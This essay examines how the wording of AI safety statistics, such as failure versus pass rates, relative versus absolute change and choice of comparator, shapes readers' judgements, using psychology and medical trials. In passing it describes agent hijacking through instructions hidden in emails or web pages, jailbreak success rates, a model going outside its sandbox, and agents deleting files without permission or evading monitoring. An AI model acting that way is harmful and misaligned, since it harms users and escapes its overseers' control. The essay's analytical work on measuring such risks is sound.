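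In one experiment, Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers have such habits by asking participants to roll a six-sided die six times. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white side. The researchers had weighted the dice so that the results would often be unexpected. When black came up three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than its share of the sides would suggest.

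### The half-full cup

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) had already found the same habit with a 4-ounce cup containing two ounces of water. 88% of speakers called the cup half full when it had previously been empty, but only 31% did when it had previously been full; the rest called it half empty. These percentages come from a blog post, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), but they fit the combined figure of 59.5% in a later journal article, *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021).

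McKenzie and Nelson also tested listeners. Participants read that Mary left her kitchen and returned to find that the contents of her glass had changed. They then had to say whether the glass had been full or empty before. Fisher reports that 80% said it had been full when Mary called the glass "half empty", compared with 50% when she called it "half full".

We can use these two sets of figures to check whether the listeners overreacted to Mary's words. Suppose a listener first thinks that a full glass and an empty glass are equally likely. Based on how the speakers chose their words, "half empty" should raise the probability of a full glass to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.12), or 85%, and "half full" should lower it to 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.88), or 26%. The gap between these predictions is 59 percentage points, but the gap among real listeners was 30. No other starting belief would make both predictions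 match the real listeners' answers. The comparison is rough because speakers and listeners had different tasks, but it suggests that people read less into the wording than they could have.

Later experiments have supported the finding. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full glass and one empty one, and asked them to pour some of the water into the empty glass and hand over "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full, and a later questionnaire indicated that they had not guessed the purpose of the test. Holleman and Pander Maat (2021) repeated this in Dutch, and found that 84% of people asked for the half-empty glass chose the one that had started full, while 60% of those asked for the half-full glass chose the one that had started empty. The effect was much weaker when they tested 16 more varied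 statements, on topics such as the share of healthy fats in supermarket food. Participants assumed that the share mentioned had risen in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the glass may be an unusually favourable example.

McKenzie and Nelson found the same habit with medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to mention a treatment's mortality rate when it was higher than normal, and listeners could infer the normal rate from the wording. A patient who does not know the normal rate therefore has some reason to worry more on hearing "20% die" than on hearing "80% survive".

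Sher and McKenzie add that wording can work as a recommendation. They asked participants to describe a research team to a supervisor. The team's success rate was the same for everyone, but some participants had read that the team was brilliant and others that it was incompetent. Those who had read that it was brilliant were much more likely to report its successes instead of its failures.

### Authors with an interest in the outcome

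If wording reveals what a speaker thinks, a reader who responds to it may be reasoning sensibly about the speaker. In a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly describe framing effects as a reasonable response to messages that carry different information. But the speakers in the cup and dice experiments had nothing to gain from either wording, whereas a developer that publishes a failure rate usually has something to gain from how it is worded.

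In preliminary experiments based on the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie found that speakers' wording leaked information about what the speakers wanted. When participants were told to persuade a listener to take the certain option, they more often chose to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved, the wording that makes people more likely to take that option. In another experiment, participants had no instruction to persuade anyone. They said which programme they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the number of people it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

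A reporter's motive can make its choice of wording uninformative about the product. Suppose an independent tester reports the pass rate rather than the failure rate for 80% of products that are safer than normal and 40% of those that are less safe. A reader who thinks both kinds are equally common and sees a pass rate should put the chance that the product is safer than normal at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If a developer has a motive to report the pass rate whatever the result, the same calculation gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, the same chance as before the reader saw the report. A reader who treats the developer like the tester will therefore overestimate the chance by 17 percentage points.

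Readers also cannot infer anything from the framing when a law or an industry template fixes the wording, because the writer did not choose it. Nor can readers who already know the normal failure rate learn anything about it from the wording. (Leong and colleagues have studied framing among readers with more and less knowledge of the subject.) In these cases information leakage does not justify a framing effect, and any remaining effect would have to come from association, the order of thoughts, salience or a misplaced habit of trust. The experiments with motivated speakers did not test whether listeners allow for the speaker's motive.

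Even an author with no motive to persuade would often report passes rather than failures. In *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, participants read 16 scenarios with figures for two years and chose a description for each. They preferred to mention the larger part when describing the latest situation, but mostly chose the part that had grown when describing the development over time. Speakers also favour the more usual word in a pair, such as "full" over "empty" or "success" over "failure". A 99% pass rate is the larger part and uses the more usual word, so reporting it reveals little about the author's motives. If failures had risen from 1% to 2%, however, a neutral author describing the change would probably mention failures, and a reader might reasonably wonder why a developer wrote "98% passed" instead.

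### The size of the effect

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on moral questions such as whose lives to save. In experiments that gave the positive and negative wordings to different groups, the average effect was d = 0.50. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results over null ones, the estimate fell to 0.22. With an effect of that size, the average person in one group would score higher than about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

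Suppose readers' judgements follow a bell curve and half of readers would approve a product described by its failures. If describing it by its successes instead shifted everyone's judgement by 0.22 standard deviations, approval would rise to about 59%. If only 5% would have approved the product described by its failures, the same shift would raise approval to about 8%.

That calculation assumes that a change in judgement carries over fully into action, which political research gives reason to doubt. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, which covers more than presenting one number in two ways. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in more realistic studies in which people met competing frames. By analogy, an official who also hears from critics and rival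 companies should be harder to sway than a customer who reads only a developer's launch announcement.

### Two medical trials

Medical researchers have tested success and failure wording in randomised trials using full pages of information, which resemble a system card more than a one-line label does. For *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,528 adults through a Norwegian television programme. Each participant imagined being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure and decided whether to take medication. Without treatment, about 70 in 1,000 such men would develop cardiovascular disease within 10 years, and the researchers assumed medication would cut this by a fifth, to 56.

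| Information shown first | Would take medication | After seeing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Number who escape disease over 10 years | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Number who get disease over 10 years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Number who get disease, per year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| No information | 80.3% | 52.6% |

People were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose medication when its benefit was described by the number who fall ill than by the number who escape illness. Carling and colleagues point out that one would expect the opposite under prospect theory, since medication is the cautious choice and people are supposed to be more cautious about gains. The result fits the salience model better, because a difference of 14 people is proportionally much larger as a fall from 70 to 56 than as a rise from 930 to 944.

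Wording mattered less than having any information. Participants who saw no figures were the keenest on medication, and all the groups became less keen after reading a fuller account with all three presentations. The four groups still differed after reading it, so the first impression still had some effect. The participants were volunteers making a hypothetical choice, and 59% of them had a university education, compared with 23% of Norwegians.

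*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect. Cochrane reviews medical evidence and publishes short summaries for the public. The researchers gave 91 first-year medical students in Croatia three summaries each. One group read that the treatment "was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the other read that it "was ineffective for 6 out of 10 people". The groups did not differ in how effective they thought the treatments were, whether they wanted their doctor to offer them, whether they would use them, or how well they understood the text.

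The students who read the negative wording rated the treatment as slightly more effective, at 17.3 against 15.8 on a scale from 3 to 30. Given the margin of error, the positive wording could have an advantage of at most a third of a point. The result for willingness to use the treatment is less conclusive. The data are compatible with an advantage of up to 1.4 points for the positive wording, so they don't rule out an effect as small as McDonald's corrected average. Buljan and colleagues had planned the trial to detect much larger differences. In a second trial, with 245 students and patients, they compared "4 out of 10" with "40%" and found no difference in understanding.

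The Cochrane summaries also explained why the treatment mattered and how good the evidence was. This information may have weakened the effect of the wording, as tasting did for the beef. But the Norwegian trial shows that people can react to wording even when they also read about disadvantages.

### "Not unsafe" scores, refusals and violations

None of these experiments used an AI document. Unlike beef labels, several common safety metrics count different things even though they look like different wordings of one result.

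Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 900 outright, gives harmless answers to 80 and provides dangerous help with 20. The developer also sends 500 harmless requests, and the model wrongly refuses 25.

| Metric | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not unsafe" score | 98% | Harmful requests that received no dangerous help |
| Violation rate | 2% | Harmful requests that received dangerous help |
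| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 90% | Harmful requests the model turned down outright |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests | 5% | Harmless requests the model turned down |

Only the "not unsafe" score and the violation rate are a true framing pair, like "lean" and "fat". The 90% refusal rate comes from the same 1,000 replies, but readers can't calculate it from the 98% score, which also includes the 80 harmless answers. If one developer publishes a "not unsafe" score of 98% and a competitor publishes a refusal rate of 90%, their models may be equally safe. A customer who prefers the first model is reacting to different definitions as well as to wording.

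The word "refusal" is also neutral, because a high refusal rate is good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones. Readers may disagree about which matters more. For example, a hospital that wants answers about drug overdoses will dislike refusals that reassure an official.

The published results for Claude Mythos 5.2 mix the two forms. The 3.1% of scenarios in which it went outside its sandbox is a failure rate, while the 89.6% for bug hunting is a success rate. People would usually describe the larger part and say that it stayed inside the sandbox in 96.9% of scenarios. A reader who applied the lesson of the half-full cup might conclude from the word "outside" that breaches had become more common, when they had become much rarer since Mythos 5. A company that wants to repair its software will see the bug-hunting rate as a success, but an official who worries about hackers could read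 it as a measure of danger.

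## Relative change, absolute change and what is counted

In the invented case of the file-deleting agent, the old version deleted files without permission in 2% of tasks and the new one does so in 1%. The developer could describe that improvement in at least three ways:

- The new agent has 50% fewer failures.
- The agent has gone from 98% safe to 99% safe.
- The new agent causes one fewer failure per 100 tasks.

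"50% fewer" is a relative change, and "one fewer per 100" is an absolute change. "98% to 99%" gives both levels, so a reader can work out either. If p₀ is the old failure rate and p₁ the new one, then

relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = (2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point

The size of a relative change depends on whether the developer counts failures or successes. Tasks with deletions fell from 2% to 1%, a relative decrease of 50%, while safe tasks rose from 98% to 99%, a relative increase of about 1%. The developer could truthfully advertise either figure.

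Readers can't work out how many failures were prevented from "50% fewer" unless they also know the old rate. In 100,000 tasks, a 50% reduction prevents 20,000 failures if the old rate was 40%, 1,000 if it was 2%, and 10 if it was 0.02%. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives a medical example, in which the claim that mammography reduces the risk of dying of breast cancer by 25% means one fewer death from it per 1,000 women.

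Relative changes can help customers estimate a new agent's failure rate when their tasks are riskier than the developer's tests. Suppose the old agent fails in 6% of a customer's tasks. If the new agent is better by the same proportion everywhere, it will fail in about 3%, whereas subtracting the one percentage point from the tests would give 5%. Customers can make this estimate only if they know their own failure rate with the old agent.

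### Doctors and health authorities

In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013) presented both kinds of description to Swedish general practitioners. At five lectures Hagström gave between 2007 and 2009, a total of 145 doctors used keypads to say whether they would take a medication themselves.

| Benefit of the medication, as the doctors read it | Would take it |
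|---|---|
| Cuts the risk of cardiovascular death over 10 years by 50% | 68% (90 of 132) |
| Raises the chance of avoiding cardiovascular death over 10 years from 98% to 99% | 18% (25 of 136) |
| Cuts the risk of a cardiovascular event over 3–4 years by 33% | 86% (55 of 64) |
| Raises the chance of avoiding a cardiovascular event over 3–4 years from 97% to 98% | 16% (10 of 62) |

Raising safety from 98% to 99% is the same as halving a 2% risk, and raising it from 97% to 98% is the same as cutting a 3% risk by a third.

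The doctors may not have contradicted themselves. The relative questions left out the baseline, so a doctor who imagined a 20% risk of death would have expected the drug to prevent ten deaths per 100 patients instead of one. The same audiences also answered both forms, with the relative one first, and "98% to 99%" may have seemed less impressive to people who had just read "50%". Hagström and colleagues concede that it might have been better to show each doctor only one form, though they doubt that showing both explains the whole difference.

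The two questions also differed in outcome, since the relative version was about falling ill and the absolute version about staying well. In the Norwegian blood-pressure trial, which used absolute numbers throughout, switching between those outcomes changed acceptance by about 10 percentage points, compared with the Swedish gaps of 50 and 70 points. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the relative form and the missing baseline account for most of the Swedish gaps.

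In a *BMJ* study closer to a regulator's situation, Fahey and colleagues asked members of health authorities how willing they would be to fund two programmes, one of which was mammography. The members read the results as a relative risk reduction, an absolute risk reduction, the proportion of patients who stayed free of the event, or the number of patients a programme must treat to prevent one event. (This number is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, so the new AI agent would have to carry out 100 tasks to prevent one deletion.) Relative reductions produced significantly higher scores than the other three formats. The difference was greater for mammography, where the outcome is rarer, as one would expect, because the same relative reduction prevents fewer events when there are fewer to prevent. If officials read AI safety metrics in the same way, the choice of format will matter most for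 the rarest failures, which include many of the worst ones.

*What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) cites studies in which the relative form also had more influence on hospital doctors, general practitioners and pharmacists. In another study it describes, patients with high blood pressure hardly ever refused treatment when they read its benefit as a relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% with the absolute reduction, 32% with the number needed to treat, and 56% with the patient's own probability of benefiting. The paper adds that a systematic review of randomised trials supported the general finding but also found that other factors can alter the effect.

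### What readers assume about the baseline

*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) gives some indication of what readers assume when they are not told the baseline. The telephone survey asked 952 adults in Michigan to imagine a friend who was very likely to develop a crippling bone disease and whose doctor had offered her a preventive drug. About 67% said she should take it.

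The researchers then randomly assigned each person to hear one more fact. Some heard that the drug would "double her risk of breast cancer", and others heard that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Support for the drug fell by more than two thirds among those who heard "double", and by much less among those who heard the numbers. Others heard that the drug would also protect her from heart disease, either cutting the risk "by more than half" or lowering it from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. Support rose in these groups, and the format made no difference to the size of the increase.

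Hembroff and colleagues attribute this to what people already believed. The heart disease numbers were roughly what respondents expected, so stating them changed little. Most people greatly overestimate their risk of cancer, so they took "double" to mean the doubling of a large risk. On this account, people reason fairly well from relative changes, but they make mistakes because they start from the wrong baseline.

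In absolute terms, the drug prevents 30 cases of heart disease per 10,000 women and causes one case of breast cancer. Twice as many people recommended it when they heard both effects in absolute terms as when they heard both in relative terms.

For AI, this suggests that "half as many failures" will mislead readers most when they have little idea of the old rate. An experienced buyer of customer-service software may know roughly how often chatbots give wrong answers, but few people could guess how often an AI agent tries to evade monitoring.

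### "20%" and "20 out of 100"

People can react differently even to the same absolute rate, depending on whether it is given as a percentage or as a number of people. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones, from hospital. Of the clinicians told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. These figures come from a later review, *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005).

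In follow-up studies, "10%" or "20%" led clinicians to picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody. The frequencies brought to mind violent patients, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone". The review connects this with an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, who offered people $1 for drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt luckier with more red beans.

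Frequencies do not always raise the perceived risk. When Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians for their own estimates, those who answered on a frequency scale gave lower likelihoods on average than those who answered in probabilities. A given likelihood then seemed more dangerous if it had come from the frequency scale. Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the answer form offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, even after instruction. The format of an agency's risk-rating form can therefore affect the estimates its staff give.

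The researchers posted questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional academy and received 409 back, so the percentages may not be typical of the profession. The study also didn't involve anything like a system card. In their trial of medical summaries, Buljan and colleagues found no difference in understanding between "4 out of 10" and "40%". This does not conflict with the result for Mr Jones, because two clinicians can understand a risk of 20% equally well and still disagree about releasing him.

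### Repeated attempts

"20 out of 100" at least specifies what the writer counted. Reports on the security of AI agents have several things to count, including attempts, scenarios and attackers. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something harmful. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

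1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. An attacker who can send emails all day may therefore care little about the success rate per attempt.

The formula also affects relative changes. Suppose an update halves the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.5%:

| Attempts | At least one success at 1% | At least one success at 0.5% | Relative reduction |
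|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

The developer can accurately report that the update stops half of all attacks, even though a customer who faces 500 attempts is nearly as likely to suffer a breach as it was before the update.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some situations are harder for a model than others. Failures therefore cluster, and repeating an easy scenario adds little danger. In the introductory example, the agent ran 500 scenarios 20 times each and failed in 1% of runs. The formula predicts at least one failure in 91 scenarios (18%), but all the failures occurred in 50. In the extreme case, 1% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never do, so running a randomly chosen scenario 100 times still carries only a 1% chance of failure.

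Although clustering makes the formula overestimate risk, the formula underestimates risk when attackers learn from their failures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor. CAISI measured a much higher success rate when it used new attacks written for that model. A success rate measured with old attacks can therefore be a poor estimate of p for current attackers.

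When a test includes enough attempts, whether a model ever failed stops being informative. CAISI has described a test with more than 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 models, in which at least one attempt succeeded against every model. By that measure, all 13 did equally badly, however many attacks each one stopped.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

A developer might instead report that a model never failed. A failure rate of 0% has the highest possible salience under the salience formula, but it may be weak evidence. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). A model with a true rate of 0.9% would do so 6.6% of the time. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure are compatible with any rate up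 to nearly 1%.

For n trials without a failure, the highest rate that survives this test solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a single failure.

A developer that reports failures sometimes has stronger evidence of safety than one that reports none. Three failures in 10,000 trials rule out failure rates above about 0.08% with 95% confidence, whereas no failures in 300 trials rule out only rates above 1%. A customer who compares only the failure counts would probably choose the less thoroughly tested product.

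The bound applies only to the kind of trial in the test. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, with 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. CAISI also had testers adapt their attacks over many rounds, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. More trials with the published attacks would not have shown how well the model resists determined attackers.

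### ChatGPT users and suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It called such conversations "extremely rare" and did not give the number of people. Journalists supplied that number using ChatGPT's weekly user count, which was more than 800 million, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

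News outlets differed in whether they emphasized the percentage or the number of people when reporting the same estimate. Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025) put the number in the headline and gave both the number and the percentage in the text. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) put the percentage in the headline and "over a million users" directly below it. Denver7, a Colorado television station, repeated OpenAI's statement that the conversations are rare, at about 0.15% of users.

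A health official planning crisis services needs the number of people affected, while somebody asking whether ChatGPT's users are unusually troubled needs the percentage and a comparable figure for the general population. The phrase "extremely rare" is harder to defend than either figure. On the European Union's scale for the side effects of medicines, which Moore and colleagues reproduce, something that happens to 1 person in 667 is "uncommon", and "very rare" means fewer than 1 in 10,000.

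OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is smaller than the share of users partly because most messages from a distressed person are about something else. The two estimates also use different criteria, since the one for messages includes both explicit and implicit signs and the one for users includes only explicit ones.

The share of people in distress also depends on the period measured. Over a year, it would stay at 0.15% if the same people were in distress every week, but the repeated-attempt formula gives 1 − 0.9985^52, or about 7.5%, if each week were an independent draw. The true annual share must be somewhere between the two, but we can't work it out from a weekly rate alone.

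OpenAI warned in a footnote that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in a million users are at risk, and the system finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. Such errors affect the percentage and the head count equally, but "1.2 million people" sounds more like a count of known individuals than "an estimated 0.15%" does.

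These numbers measure how many users are in distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. When OpenAI reported those failures, it led with a relative change. It estimated that the updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics, and repeated the claim in the opening paragraph of the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For suicide and self-harm, it estimated that failures in real use fell by 65%, but gave no starting rate. That could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

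OpenAI did give both levels for a set of deliberately difficult test conversations:

| Test conversations | Compliant before | Compliant after | Absolute change | Relative fall in failures | Relative rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 14 points | 61% | 18% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65 points | 89% | 241% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 47 points | 94% | 94% |

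A company that wanted to impress would report the 61% fall in failures for suicide and self-harm, and the 241% rise in compliance for psychosis. The fall in failures is the larger percentage when the old compliance score was above 50%, and the rise in compliance is larger when the old score was below 50%.

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Applying the remaining 9% of failures to the 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000 a week, therefore does not show how many people ChatGPT mishandles. Outsiders cannot calculate that number without an absolute rate for ordinary use. The coverage shows that journalists noticed the head count, but it is not evidence that the figure changed any regulator's or customer's decision.

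### The DeepSeek ratios

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on even the safest DeepSeek model were on average "12 times more likely" to obey malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. The announcement did not include the rates behind that ratio. They could have been 96% and 8%, or 1.2% and 0.1%. A reader can deduce only that the US rate was no higher than about 8%, since 12 times anything larger would exceed 100%.

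The announcement did include both rates for jailbreaking. With a common technique, DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models to 8%. The ratio is also about 12, and the absolute gap is 86 percentage points. Readers can see from the two rates that DeepSeek's safeguards failed almost entirely, which they could not have learned from "12 times" alone.

Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when harmful requests were combined with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek complied in 95% to 100% of tests and US models in 5% to 12%. Depending on which ends of those ranges one compares, DeepSeek was 8 to 20 times as likely to comply, while the absolute gap was 83 to 95 percentage points. A ratio cannot be calculated at all when the lower rate is zero. In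 the hijacking tests, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports phishing emails in 48% of attempts on a DeepSeek model and in none on the leading US model.

Other findings in the announcement have similar gaps. It reports that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did, but doesn't give the number for the US models. It also reports that downloads of DeepSeek models grew by nearly 1,000%, to about 11 times the starting number, which it doesn't give. The best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking, which could mean a relative difference, such as 60% against 50%, or an absolute one, such as 70% against 50%.

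*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) lists the 12-fold and fourfold ratios among the findings, but not the 94% and 8% rates. It also quotes a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models, which suggests a reader who had already made up their mind. In the documented official response, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick cited no rates or ratios, and his own department had run the evaluation. His statement shows what the administration wanted readers to conclude, but not whether the ratios had persuaded anyone. The absolute numbers for jailbreaking were at least as damning as the ratios, so a preference for ratios need not have been an attempt to exaggerate.

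### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, the independent firm that runs it, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of those questions and mostly declined to answer the rest. A hurried buyer could easily take it to mean that the model's answers are wrong more often than right.

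To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, one also needs its accuracy:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

If the model answered 70% of questions correctly, it would be wrong on 60% of the other 30%, or 18% of the whole test. At 90% accuracy, it would be wrong on 60% of the other 10%, or 6% of the whole test.

The firm's denominator usefully separates how many questions a model can answer from whether it declines the ones it can't, and a buyer may well want a model that declines them. But the rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 wrongly, and declines the other 200. After an update, it correctly answers 150 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes.

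| Wrong answers as a share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |
| All questions | 20% | 20% |
| Questions the model answered | 25% | 21% |

The model still gives the same 200 wrong answers after the update. How buyers read the published rate is undocumented, but a buyer who compared only hallucination rates would reject the update. The last row is the relevant one for a buyer whose staff will act on the model's answers without checking them, and on that measure the update is an improvement.

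## The choice of comparison

Very few buyers of AI agents know how often such agents usually delete files without permission. A buyer who reads that one agent does so in 1% of tasks therefore needs a reference point to judge that figure. The most readily available one is the comparator, which is the model, product, group of people or earlier version whose result the developer reports beside the new one.

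Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, tested how much readers depend on comparison figures to judge an unfamiliar score. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score for the applicant, either 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, on an exam they didn't know. Some students also knew the average score, some knew the best and worst scores, and the rest had no other information about the exam.

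| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew neither the average score nor the range rated the best and worst possible applicants almost alike. Those who knew the average separated good applicants from bad but made little distinction within each group, so a score just above average was rated nearly as highly as a perfect one. Only students who knew the range used the whole scale. If buyers read failure rates the same way, a developer that gives only the industry average for comparison gains a lot by being slightly better than average and little more by being far better.

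Comparisons do not always change people's minds. Moore and colleagues describe a study in which emergency patients in Boston imagined a diagnostic test with a trivial radiation risk. The researchers compared the risk to 20 chest X-rays, a few cigarettes, a 150-mile drive or two and a half years of household radon. Between 40% and 60% of patients refused the test whichever comparison was used, although they already accepted similar risks by smoking, driving or living in Boston. Similarly, a reader who learns that an AI agent makes no more mistakes than a human clerk may still not want the agent.

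### Side by side or one at a time

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which the person sees several together. A customer who reads one system card is close to separate evaluation, while a purchasing department with a table of suppliers is doing joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, because people who see one option usually remember others.

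One of their experiments used a number that resembles a failure rate. In it, 202 students said how much they would pay for a CD player. One model held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. The students knew that less distortion was better, but most had no idea what level was normal. Half of them also read that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

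| How students saw the players | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | $212 | $256 |
| Both together | $228 | $204 |
| One alone, with the range | $222 | $177 |
| Both together, with the range | $222 | $186 |

Students who saw one player without the normal range for distortion judged it by the number of discs, which they understood. Those who saw both players noticed that one had three times as much distortion, and their preference reversed. One sentence giving the normal range had the same effect as showing the second player, which is encouraging for anyone who designs a reporting format. A failure rate of 0.01% is just as hard to judge alone, and a buyer who cannot judge it will probably rely on price and features.

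Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) summarises a replication with 403 participants. The replication again found that people who see only one option can value the lesser option more, with effects from d = 0.32 to d = 0.99, but it found weaker evidence that people who see both prefer the greater option.

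The dinnerware effect could also occur with system cards. Suppose one developer publishes 24 safety tests and its model passes them all. Another publishes the same 24 passes, seven more passes, and three failures. Someone who reads only the second card may think less of that model than someone who reads only the first card thinks of the other, although the second developer tested more and hid nothing. Nobody has run this experiment with system cards, but if the effect carries over, developers would benefit from leaving tests out.

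*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls it "far too simple" to conclude that regulators should always compare products side by side. People who see options together may give weight to a difference that they would never notice in use. For example, two agents that fail in 0.9% and 1.1% of tasks look clearly ranked in a table, but few customers would notice the difference when using them. In an experiment on this "distinction bias", people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 expected a larger difference in the author's happiness than was found between people who imagined only one of the outcomes. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* records only one replication, which it lists as mixed.

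### What the options suggest about the market

The reversals may be reasonable if readers can learn something about the first option from the second. Sher and McKenzie suggest that readers treat the options in front of them as a sample of what is available. Their work on information leakage similarly explained some framing effects as reasonable inferences.

Their test adapted an experiment in which students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in an unfamiliar language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. In the original experiment, students who saw both offered the experienced programmer $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only the experienced programmer offered $26,800, and those who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700.

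Sher and McKenzie repeated this in 2014 and also asked participants, after they had seen one or both candidates, to estimate how many programs a typical applicant would have written. The estimates differed greatly depending on whom participants had seen. The researchers then gave these estimates as background information to a second group, whose members each evaluated one candidate. Their evaluations showed the full reversal, although none of them had seen both candidates. Beliefs about what is normal were therefore enough to produce the effect, without a separate error in how people compare candidates.

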